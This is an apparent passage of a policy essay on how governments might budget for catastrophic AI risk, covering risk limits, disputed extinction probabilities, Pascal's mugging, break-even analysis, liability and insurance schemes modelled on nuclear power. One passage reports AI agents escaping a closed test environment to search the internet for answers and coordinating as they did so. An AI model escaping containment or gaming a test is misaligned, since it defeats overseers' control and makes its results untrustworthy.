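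Supporters of limits have two replies. Regulators can use the risk limit to decide where to set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, and then check only the capabilities. They can also require developers to show that they are below the limit before proceeding. This requirement is convincing in principle, but with today's methods it might stop every advanced model, including safe ones. Capability thresholds are more workable, though linking them to a particular probability is a matter of judgement.

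### Dividing a limit among companies

Companies can each obey a limit and still cause an unacceptable risk together. With about 440 reactors worldwide, even if every reactor met the goal of 1 in 10,000 a year, there would be core damage somewhere about every 23 years. If three AI companies each caused a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of one within a year would be

1 − 0.99³⁶ = 30%.

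With ten companies it would be 70%.

A regulator could limit the total risk and divide it, as aviation regulators did. They started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those to failures in aircraft systems, and assumed that an airliner's systems could fail in about 100 ways that would destroy it. Dividing 1 in 10 million by 100 gave each type of failure a limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour. Gan's ceiling also starts with a total for the industry. A regulator would then have to reduce every company's share when a new company entered, or let companies trade their shares.

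Companies would find it hard to do this on their own. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat an agreement among AI companies to slow down as illegal collusion to restrict output. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so companies would probably need government involvement or a new law. Competition also weakens the limits companies set for themselves. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

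Total risk also grows with time. Gan's industry ceiling, applied for 30 months, guarantees only that the chance of catastrophe is at most 77%, which is higher than the 75% he assumes with no ceiling. His policy of learning first does far better because the risk stays below the ceiling for most of the period. He suggests that a limit on cumulative risk would bound the total directly. But to guarantee a total below 1% over 30 months with a constant monthly ceiling, a government would have to set that ceiling at about 0.03% for the whole industry. On his central assumptions, safety research would need at least 38 months to bring the risk down to that level, so the final model would arrive at least 20 months late.

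## The case against budgeting on unreliable probabilities

Budgeting by expected cost, adding weight for the worst outcomes and limiting risk all require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Sceptics argue that no estimate for the worst AI harms is reliable enough to justify a budget. Published estimates disagree. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts it above 10% for the next decade, as Philip Ball reports in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Speaking to Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, compared it to the chance that aliens land tomorrow.

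If a life is valued at $10 million, each percentage-point reduction in the risk that everyone in the United States dies is worth $34 trillion, more than a year of US GDP. The justified budget would be almost unlimited using Irving's figure and almost zero using Kaplan's.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case against using these probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their website AI as Normal Technology. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic.

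An inductive estimate relies on past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparable cases for human extinction from AI. None of these cases shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

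A deductive estimate relies on a theory of how the event happens. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact must be to throw up enough dust to destroy agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much shakier than the theory behind asteroid estimates, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

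That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's own judgement. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and trained forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance of extinction by 2100. Afterwards, the experts' 75th-percentile estimate was still at least 100 times the forecasters' 25th-percentile estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think the participants' written reasons were the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

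Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that forecasters' past records don't show whom to believe about unlikely events. One forecaster always reports the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. True probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the second forecaster is wrong on only about one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. If the two answer different questions, luck affects their average scores far more than this small difference in accuracy does. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

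The result depends heavily on that set-up. Suppose both forecasters answer the same thousand questions, all about events whose true chance is between 0% and 1%. About five of the events will happen, while the second forecaster's answers imply ten. The chance of ten or more happening is only about 3%, so a tester would usually notice the exaggeration. The stronger objection is that forecasters who are accurate about dam failures and coups may not be as accurate about AI.

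Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect probability estimates to be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a note that the score rewards an unsure forecaster for reporting the average of the probabilities that seem possible, which may be well above the median. This is not a problem for budgeting, because expected cost depends on the average.

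Their political objection is that a government must be able to explain a costly policy to the people who pay for it, and should not restrict anyone's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. As they note, this counts more against licensing AI models than against paying for research.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that it is hard to see how they can be confident about this if nobody can estimate the risk. Kaplan's comparison with aliens has the same problem, because "very unlikely" is also a probability estimate.

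Waiting for better evidence is dangerous too. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, after members of Congress told him there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares such demands for evidence with the arguments that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies once used to delay regulation. It recommends evidence-producing policies, which need much less proof to justify.

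### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, as firms reorganise around it, and people to stay in control of important decisions. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

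Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research could help to settle the question. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid named YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because more measurement can't settle whether the war will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing goals that its makers did not intend, as the most speculative AI risk. They argue that if a shopping robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, its makers would redesign it long before anyone gave it power over something important.

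Events in 2026 only partly support this. Mounk told Kaplan that AI agents escaped a closed test environment to look for answers on the internet, and coordinated with one another as they did so. The bad behaviour showed up in testing, where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it, but the test environment failed to contain the agents.

Uncertainty about a 2% risk doesn't make it smaller, but it does affect what to fund first. More telescope time to track an asteroid costs much less than deflecting it, and the nearest equivalents to telescope time for AI are research, monitoring and incident reports.

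Narayanan and Kapoor call many of the measures they recommend "no regret" because these should help whatever AI turns out to be. They want governments to pay for research on AI risks, hire technical experts, build early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers and help software developers use AI to defend their systems. They are more cautious in supporting competition and openly available models, because these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Policymakers should be ready to change course on those two policies.

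The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* restated the case in May 2026 in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. It argues that limiting access to powerful models gains at most a few months, because openly available models are only a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted more time would have to control what people may publish and research. According to the paper, resilience worked better against computer worms and viruses, where companies paid people to report flaws, improved their software and used automated bug-finding tools that were also available to attackers. Against biological attacks, it recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

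They admit that the change was painful for computer security, since for a time 15-year-olds could shut down major websites. They also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are exposed now, and they think the US government is bad at the patient coordination that resilience requires. They call for heavy investment but don't say how much.

Other writers responded to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2026. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early effects would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies, though it accepts that some of their policy conclusions may be right. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* agrees that there is no empirical method for calculating the chance of extinction, but argues that people can reject the prediction and still take precautions. That is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

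### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers have a separate objection, which would apply even if the probabilities were reliable. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake can justify absurd decisions. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger with no weapon who asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to repay him in extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will do this. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days:

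1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 expected days, for the price of one.

Pascal hands over the wallet. A lower probability would not have saved him, because the mugger could have promised more.

The philosopher Dylan Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces the magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub says that a deadly plague is coming and that buying him a pint will keep a vaccine factory open. Pascal's descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the factory story one in a million, so the chance that both are true is one in a quadrillion. If humanity survives, ten quadrillion people might live in the future, and the pint saves ten lives on average. Even if humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, the pint is worth a tenth of a life, or some 2,000 days. (Balfour's stranger says 200, which seems to be a slip.)

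Posner saw a danger in counting all future people, because a department could then defend almost any project by claiming that it slightly lowers the risk of extinction. One reply is that a rival could make an equally good case for the opposite decision, so the two cancel out. Balfour's stranger answers that they would cancel exactly only by coincidence, and that with stakes this large any small difference decides the matter.

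In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The idea dates to the early eighteenth century, when the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* explains. But its supporters disagree about where to set the threshold. The French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, while Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, 200 billion times lower.

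When an analyst ignores probabilities below a threshold, the result also depends on how finely they divide the possibilities. A 1% risk of an AI catastrophe might consist of 10,000 detailed scenarios, each with a one in a million chance. An analyst who ignored every scenario less likely than 1 in 10,000 would conclude that there was no risk. Similarly, a ten-mile drive in the United States carries about a 1 in 8 million chance of death. Motorists who ignored the danger of each trip would never wear seatbelts, although about 1 in 100 Americans die on the roads.

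Hayden Wilkinson, another philosopher, defends following expected value even at tiny probabilities. One of his arguments is that a slightly lower chance of a much better result is usually worth taking. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows where this can lead. Suppose a dying person has a ticket for one more year of life and can swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. The next ticket offers a 99.9% × 99.9% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap seems sensible, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any extra time is about 2 in 10^22. To avoid this result, a person must at some point refuse a tiny extra risk however great the reward, or prefer each ticket to the one before it without preferring the last to the first.

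Wilkinson thinks the alternatives to expected value are worse. For example, some of them make the right choice today depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, because those people's welfare changes the total to which today's gains are added. He may be right about individual choices, but a finance ministry that used expected value would have to fund whichever department described the largest stakes.

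### Whether the problem applies at 1%

A 1% risk is far more probable than the payoff in Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging. It is also higher than the 1 in 300 chance of a home fire, which people insure against. It would even exceed Buffon's threshold for ignoring a risk, the strictest mentioned here.

Even when the risk of a catastrophe is large, a budget may change it only slightly. A programme might lower a 1% risk by a few millionths, and one researcher's salary might lower it by a few billionths. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such causes to voting in an election, where one vote almost never decides the result but few people regard voting as a mugging. The comparison is fair for a government, which makes thousands of decisions on behalf of hundreds of millions of people. If it ignored every change in risk smaller than 1 in 10,000, it would also have to abolish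 the many safety rules that cut people's risk of death by 1 in 100,000.

Uncertain evidence is a better reason to discount a small probability than the probability's size. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes ignoring a known chance, such as a lottery ticket's chance of winning, from ignoring a low subjective probability that reflects uncertainty about how the world works. The claim that a new institute would lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion relies on the second kind of probability, because nobody could tell that number from zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore stronger when applied to small projects than to the risk as a whole.

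David Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that supporters have also overstated what future people add. Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, 20%. Someone who survives this century's risk can expect humanity to last for 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, therefore adds 2% × 5 = 0.1 centuries of value. If the risk were only 1% a century, survivors could expect 100 centuries, but cutting the risk by a tenth would remove only 0.1 percentage points, and 0.1% × 100 is again 0.1 centuries. In general, with r for the risk, f for the fraction removed and v for the value of a century,

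gain = (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

In Thorstad's model, the gain from prevention does not depend on the level of risk and can't exceed the value of one century. People who believe that humanity is in great danger usually think the danger makes prevention far more valuable, but in this model it does not.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk fell to 0.01% per century after this one, survivors could expect 10,000 centuries, and the same cut from 20% to 18% would be worth 200 centuries, 2,000 times as much. Longtermists therefore have to argue that this century is unusually dangerous and later ones will be much safer, which nobody can check. Thorstad's argument doesn't affect Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which counts only people alive during the decade.

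### Money for measured harms

Money spent on speculative harms might have paid for protection against harms we can already measure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, discrimination, mass surveillance and growing inequality matter far more than catastrophes. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that concern about extinction distracts from AI harms that we can observe today.

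Suppose a road-safety programme saves a life for every $2 million. Spending $10 billion on it would save 5,000 lives a year. If a life is valued at $10 million, $10 billion of AI safety work would pass a cost-benefit test if it saved 1,000 lives on average, but the government would do better to spend the money on roads unless the AI work saved 5,000. Supporters can easily overlook this, because a cost-benefit test compares a programme with leaving the money with taxpayers.

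AI safety spending does not always displace other spending. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $10 billion for AI safety need not come from road safety or any other particular programme. Displacement is more likely within a small agency, or where programmes compete for the few people with the right technical skills. Safety measures such as incident reporting and better computer security also reduce some ordinary harms.

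### Break-even analysis

Supporters of spending can avoid much of the dispute about probabilities by asking a different question. Instead of estimating the risk, they calculate how much of it a measure would have to remove in order to be worth its cost:

break-even risk reduction = cost ÷ value of the loss avoided.

For a programme that costs $10 billion a year and might prevent the death of everyone in the United States,

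$10 billion ÷ (340 million × $10 million) = $10 billion ÷ $3,400 trillion ≈ 0.0000029.

The programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe this year by about 3 in a million. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a similar approach by a doctoral researcher, who first finds the probability at which a decision would change, because a probability of doom matters only for particular decisions.

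US agencies have long used the method for terrorism, where they cannot give a reliable probability of attack. White House guidance has recommended it since 2003 for rules whose benefits are hard to quantify, and the Department of Homeland Security often calculates how many attacks a rule would have to prevent. The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller applied it to airport body scanners, which were expected to cost $1.2 billion a year. They assumed that a successful bombing would cost $2 billion to $50 billion and that the scanners would cut the risk by 5% to 10%. At the middle of both ranges,

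$1.2 billion ÷ (7.5% × $26 billion) = 0.6 attacks a year.

The scanners would therefore be worthwhile only if terrorists would otherwise carry out more than one successful bombing every two years. Successful bombings are rare, so the scanners probably aren't worthwhile.

Nobody has a similar record for AI against which to judge 3 in a million. Whether that number is achievable depends on how large the risk is to begin with.

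| Yearly chance of everyone in the US dying, without the programme | Share of the risk that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 29% |
| 1 in 1 million | More than all of it |

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median trained forecaster put it at 0.38%. Spread evenly over 78 years, these are about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. To justify $10 billion a year, the programme would have to remove 0.8% of the risk by the experts' estimate and 6% by the forecasters'. Many people who disagree about the size of the risk could agree that this budget is reasonable if they believe research, testing and security can remove a few percent of the risk.

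Sceptics can reject that last step. A programme that sounds useful may achieve nothing, or may increase the risk by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose it has a 60% chance of lowering the yearly risk by 5 in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The average reduction is 1 in a million (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5), and the programme fails the test. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the effects of AI policy are uncertain in direction as well as size. A ban on open models also has drawbacks, such as restricting people's freedom, that break-even analysis leaves out unless someone puts a price on them.

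The test also becomes too easy to pass for small sums. A $10 million grant breaks even if it lowers the risk by 3 in a billion, and no critic could prove that it wouldn't. Officials can guard against this by adding up the risk reductions claimed for all AI safety programmes, since the total can't exceed the risk itself. This limits the programmes' combined value to about $166 billion a year on the trained forecasters' estimate and about $1.3 trillion on the experts' estimate. The size of the risk therefore matters little when a government is deciding whether to spend $10 billion, but a great deal when it is considering several percent of GDP.

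### Robust decision-making

Another way to budget without a trusted probability is to look for a policy that performs acceptably across many possible futures. Researchers at RAND developed a version called robust decision-making, which water planners have used to prepare for uncertain rainfall and demand. Analysts simulate several candidate policies in a large number of futures and look for the conditions under which each one fails. They often measure failure by regret, the difference between a policy's result and the result of the best policy for that future.

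In an invented example, a government can do nothing, spend $10 billion a year on resilience, or restrict AI development at a cost of $300 billion a year. Resilience removes 10% of the risk that everyone in the country dies and prevents $11 billion in damage from ordinary cyberattacks and outbreaks. Restriction removes half of the risk. The table gives each policy's yearly net benefit in billions of dollars.

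| Policy | No risk | Risk of 1 in 100,000 a year | Risk of 1 in 1,000 a year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Resilience | 1 | 4 | 341 | 1,059 |
| Restriction | −300 | −283 | 1,400 | 301 |

Resilience is a "no regret" policy in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense because it is better than doing nothing in every column. If the highest possible risk were 1 in 100,000, it would also be the best choice in every column. Once the government includes a risk of 1 in 1,000, resilience still helps but forgoes more than $1 trillion of benefit each year, and restriction has the smallest regret. The reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the same point by asking whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

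A government could make the choice in stages, paying for resilience now and preparing restrictions to impose only if warning signs appeared. *Radical Optionality* defends this kind of strategy, arguing that governments should build the capacity to respond to a broad range of AI scenarios because nobody knows what the most advanced systems will be able to do. The strategy works if the signs come early enough to act on.

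In the example, restriction becomes better than resilience when the yearly risk is above about 1 in 4,500. Officials would find it much easier to judge whether the risk is above that threshold than to estimate its exact size, but they would still be judging a probability. The typical AI expert in the 2022 tournament put the risk at 1 in 2,600, above the threshold, while the typical trained forecaster put it at 1 in 20,000, far below it.

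## The case for making developers and insurers carry the cost

Supporters of liability would let developers, instead of officials, judge the probability of harm. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has reason to spend as much on safety as an official budgeting by expected cost would choose. The developer also knows things about its own systems that outsiders don't, and it loses its own money if it judges badly.

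### What a developer has to lose

The argument works only if the developer can pay. Suppose a developer with $100 billion to lose carries on the activity in the three-outcome example. It can pay for a $1 billion loss in full, but it would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the $1 trillion loss. Its expected cost is

(5% × $1 billion) + (0.1% × $100 billion) = $50 million + $100 million = $0.15 billion a year.

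Victims and taxpayers carry $0.9 billion of the $1.05 billion expected cost to society. Economists would call the developer judgment-proof because the damages would exceed its assets and insurance.

A judgment-proof developer also spends too little on prevention. Halving the chance of the $1 trillion loss is worth $500 million a year to society but saves the developer only $50 million. If the precautions cost $300 million a year, the developer would turn them down, even though they would leave society $200 million a year better off.

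### Strict liability

Under ordinary US accident law, a victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that, in practice, courts compare the defendant's conduct with its industry's usual practice. If no AI company does the $300 million of safety work, a developer that skips it is following usual practice, and victims may get nothing.

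Cristian Trout favours strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic AI accidents, so that the developer would pay however careful it had been. US courts already apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. Trout would also cap the total and make liability exclusive, so that victims could claim only from the developer and not from its suppliers or customers. The developer's insurer would then know the most it might have to pay. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI, but the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported his research and his employer did not.

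The developer's expected cost of $0.15 billion already assumes strict liability. If victims had to prove negligence and could do so only half the time, it would fall to $0.075 billion. Strict liability removes the need for that proof, but it doesn't remove the larger obstacle, which is bankruptcy. It may also discourage useful work. Developers collect only part of the benefit when their systems help to cure a disease, so a developer that pays for all the harm might hold back a system that would do more good than harm.

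### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would make developers pay for the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to insure while they still can. When an accident does modest damage but reveals that the developer was taking such a risk, he would let courts add punitive damages for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a report to which Weil contributed, describes the aim as making the developer bear the expected loss from the catastrophe it narrowly avoided.

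Suppose that every $1 billion accident in the example is a near miss for the $1 trillion disaster. There are 50 such accidents for each disaster (5% ÷ 0.1%), so each accident corresponds to a 2% chance of disaster. After the developer went bankrupt, $900 billion of the disaster would remain unpaid. The punitive damages for each accident should therefore be

2% × $900 billion = $18 billion,

on top of $1 billion in compensation. The developer's expected cost becomes

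(5% × $19 billion) + (0.1% × $100 billion) = $0.95 billion + $0.1 billion = $1.05 billion,

which equals the cost to society. Halving the chance of the disaster would now save the developer the full $500 million a year, provided courts noticed that the chance had fallen.

That proviso is the main weakness. A court would have to know the 2% figure, and it couldn't get that from any record of past disasters. If the true figure were 0.2%, the right award would be $1.8 billion, so an $18 billion award would be ten times too high. A disaster could also happen without a near miss first. US law is another obstacle, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one is 18 times.

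Large awards would also give developers a reason to hide near misses. Trout and colleagues want governments to adjust liability and court disclosure rules so that companies do not gain by hiding or destroying evidence of incidents.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance turns a rare future loss into a yearly premium. If a firm's premium reflects its own risk, the firm saves money by becoming safer, even if it could never have paid for the loss itself. But if the loss would bankrupt a firm, the firm has no reason to insure against damages it will never pay, so supporters want the law to require insurance.

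Insurance can also make a firm careless, because somebody else now pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout sets two conditions for insurance to reduce harm despite it. First, something must already be distorting the firm's incentives in a way an insurer can correct, such as a lack of assets, a race for customers, overconfident founders or the hope of a government rescue. Second, the insurer must control the firm's behaviour enough to outweigh the moral hazard. It can do this by inspecting the firm, varying the premium or refusing cover to firms that skip basic precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require multi-factor authentication.

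The evidence from pollution insurance fits this account. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made firms less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking waste tanks seems to have reduced harm. Insurers have more reason to monitor clients that could cost them a lot, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

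Nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals, which their policyholders own. Members share the savings from fewer accidents and monitor one another. Competition weakens insurers' incentive to improve safety, since a rival that paid for no safety research can offer a lower price to a client that another insurer has made safer. A single insurer for the whole industry would keep more of the gain, but under a negligence rule it might prefer not to raise the industry's standards, because courts would then expect more of all its clients.

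Insurers also have to price a risk with almost no history. Trout looks at how they handled four others. They did well with nuclear accidents and, in life insurance, with pandemics, which they had long included in their models. They did badly with terrorism before September 2001 and with business closures during Covid-19, which they had not thought to price. The nuclear comparison makes them look somewhat better than they were, because policy limits meant they never had to price the whole of a disaster. AI insurers at least know which disasters people fear, but they have no past losses to help them estimate how common those disasters are.

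### Whether AI developers could pay

Trout asks whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt the leading developers. He chose that figure because no company seems to hold more liability cover. Using finances from mid-2025, he finds bankruptcy extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each of which had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets. He thinks smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not pay a judgment that large. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived if investors had been willing to put in more money after the accident.

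The result surprised Trout, who had argued earlier that lack of assets was the industry's main distortion. He now puts more weight on the race for customers, on safety research that one company pays for and its rivals copy, on the damage one company's accident would do to every company's reputation, and on overconfidence in young companies. He expects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash, but this is an intuition and he has no data on it.

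Some of these companies have since become much richer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog thezvi analyzing the document Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, reports that the company has about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. A $20 billion judgment would take about 15% of the money on hand. A $1 trillion judgment would be more than seven times that amount, and suppliers might claim alongside the victims. If they claimed the full $800 billion and ranked equally with the victims, the victims would get about $73 billion. Suppliers would probably claim less, since they could rent the computers to others.

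Trout's finding therefore holds for a $20 billion loss but not for the largest losses, and $20 billion of compulsory cover would do little to change that. For a developer with $100 billion of its own, the cover would raise the expected annual cost from $150 million to $170 million, even if the insurer priced the risk perfectly. For a start-up with only $100 million, it would raise that cost from $5 million to $70 million. A compulsory policy has a strong financial effect on small developers, perhaps strong enough to drive them out of business, but it influences large ones mainly through inspections and shared research.

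### Trout's choice of mandate

Trout compares two ways of writing an insurance requirement.

| Feature | Version he expects to fail | Version he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and many businesses that use AI | Only the few developers with the most advanced models |
| Which harms | A wide range, with insurers free to exclude catastrophes | Specific catastrophes, including weapons and infrastructure failures that insurers normally exclude |
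| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only an outside insurer with a strong credit rating |

The last row matters because many large companies own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive would satisfy the law without an outsider checking the developer's work.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects that none would sell much more than $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, two to four times the average payout of $52 million in the example. He would therefore encourage the leading developers to form a mutual insurer, which could return any surplus to them and borrow their engineers. If they refused,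 the government could force insurance companies to set up a joint pool, which would charge more.

Trout concludes that requiring insurance could do a great deal for AI safety, but only if governments design the requirement carefully. He concedes that insurers would struggle, at least at first, to tell safe developers from dangerous ones, but they could still charge larger-scale developers more, which would discourage companies from expanding too fast. He also accepts that officials might come to rely on private inspectors and never build expertise of their own.

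### The nuclear model

Trout's main precedent is the insurance scheme for American nuclear power. When the government began licensing commercial reactors, electricity companies largely refused to build them without affordable insurance, which insurers did not offer. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now has three layers.

| Layer | Who pays for harm to the public | Amount |
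|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurance companies behind the plant's policy | About $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | The operators of all US reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion in total |
| Government | Taxpayers, if Congress votes for it | No fixed amount |

The private policy comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what the engineers find. The policy pays no matter which supplier or contractor caused the accident, so victims do not have to work out whom to blame.

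The industry pool collects nothing until an accident at some plant does more than $500 million of damage. Every operator then owes a share for each of its reactors, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year per reactor. The full $15 billion would take more than six years to arrive. (Trout and colleagues put the pool at about $13 billion, a figure that seems to predate an inflation adjustment in 2023.)

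The Act caps liability, so once the pool is exhausted, nobody automatically owes victims more, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation. In the early decades the government sold operators explicit cover, and Trout and colleagues say the scheme has brought the government a modest net gain.

No accident has drawn on the industry pool, so the scheme's record does not show how it would handle a disaster. Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American plant, cost the insurers about $71 million. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen (well over $100 billion), many times what the two American layers would provide.

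The effect on safety is easier to see. After Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects every plant. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures the operators' own property, gives discounts to plants that do well in these inspections. Serious incidents then declined sharply, though some of the credit must go to government regulators, who tightened their rules over the same period.

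Trout and colleagues propose a similar structure for AI. Private insurers would pay first, then the leading developers through a mutual, and the government would cover the largest losses. In return, the government could demand better security, more openness and a share of the premiums.

The comparison is weaker for AI because only a handful of leading developers could share the bill, compared with about 95 reactors. Five developers could raise $15 billion by paying $3 billion each, but covering the $1 trillion loss would take $200 billion each. They would also have to find the money while frightened customers and investors were leaving the whole industry.

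The nuclear industry's shared liability pool gives each operator only a weak incentive to be careful. An operator whose one reactor caused a $15 billion disaster would owe the pool about $158 million, the same as every other operator with one reactor. Nuclear operators have another reason to be careful, because a meltdown would destroy a plant worth billions of dollars. An AI disaster might not destroy anything the developer owns, so a similar pool for AI developers would depend much more on its members' willingness to police one another.

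### Catastrophe bonds and a state backstop

A catastrophe bond raises money in advance from investors instead of insurers, and a trust holds it. The investors earn more interest than on safe bonds, but if a specified disaster happens, some or all of their money goes to pay claims. Supporters hope the bond's price would also show how likely investors think an AI disaster is. But a high price might reflect only investors' ignorance, since the developer knows far more than they do. Trout and colleagues add that issuing a bond would still require the same costly risk assessment as insurance. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover against cyberattacks.

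Only a state backstop could cover most of a $1 trillion loss. If the government provided it free, developers would have less reason to be careful. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme, set up after the attacks of September 2001, has had that effect.

The government could instead charge for the cover, as Trout suggests. In the example, a fair fee for the unpaid part of the disaster would be

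0.1% × $900 billion = $0.9 billion a year.

This would raise the developer's total expected cost to $1.05 billion, as Weil's damages would. But if the chance of disaster were 0.01%, the fair fee would be $90 million, so an official would have to decide which probability was right. The scheme would then no longer avoid a central estimate for the losses that matter most. It would still let the government collect money before a disaster, whereas a court can act only afterwards.

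### Unpriced cover and growing losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues for building an AI insurance market quickly. Trout and three colleagues at AIUC worked on it with staff from the insurers Generali and QBE and the brokers Aon and Tysers. All of these companies could profit from such a market. Academics and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed, though not every contributor endorses every claim, according to a note. After the paper was released in July 2026, some people in the industry called the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026).

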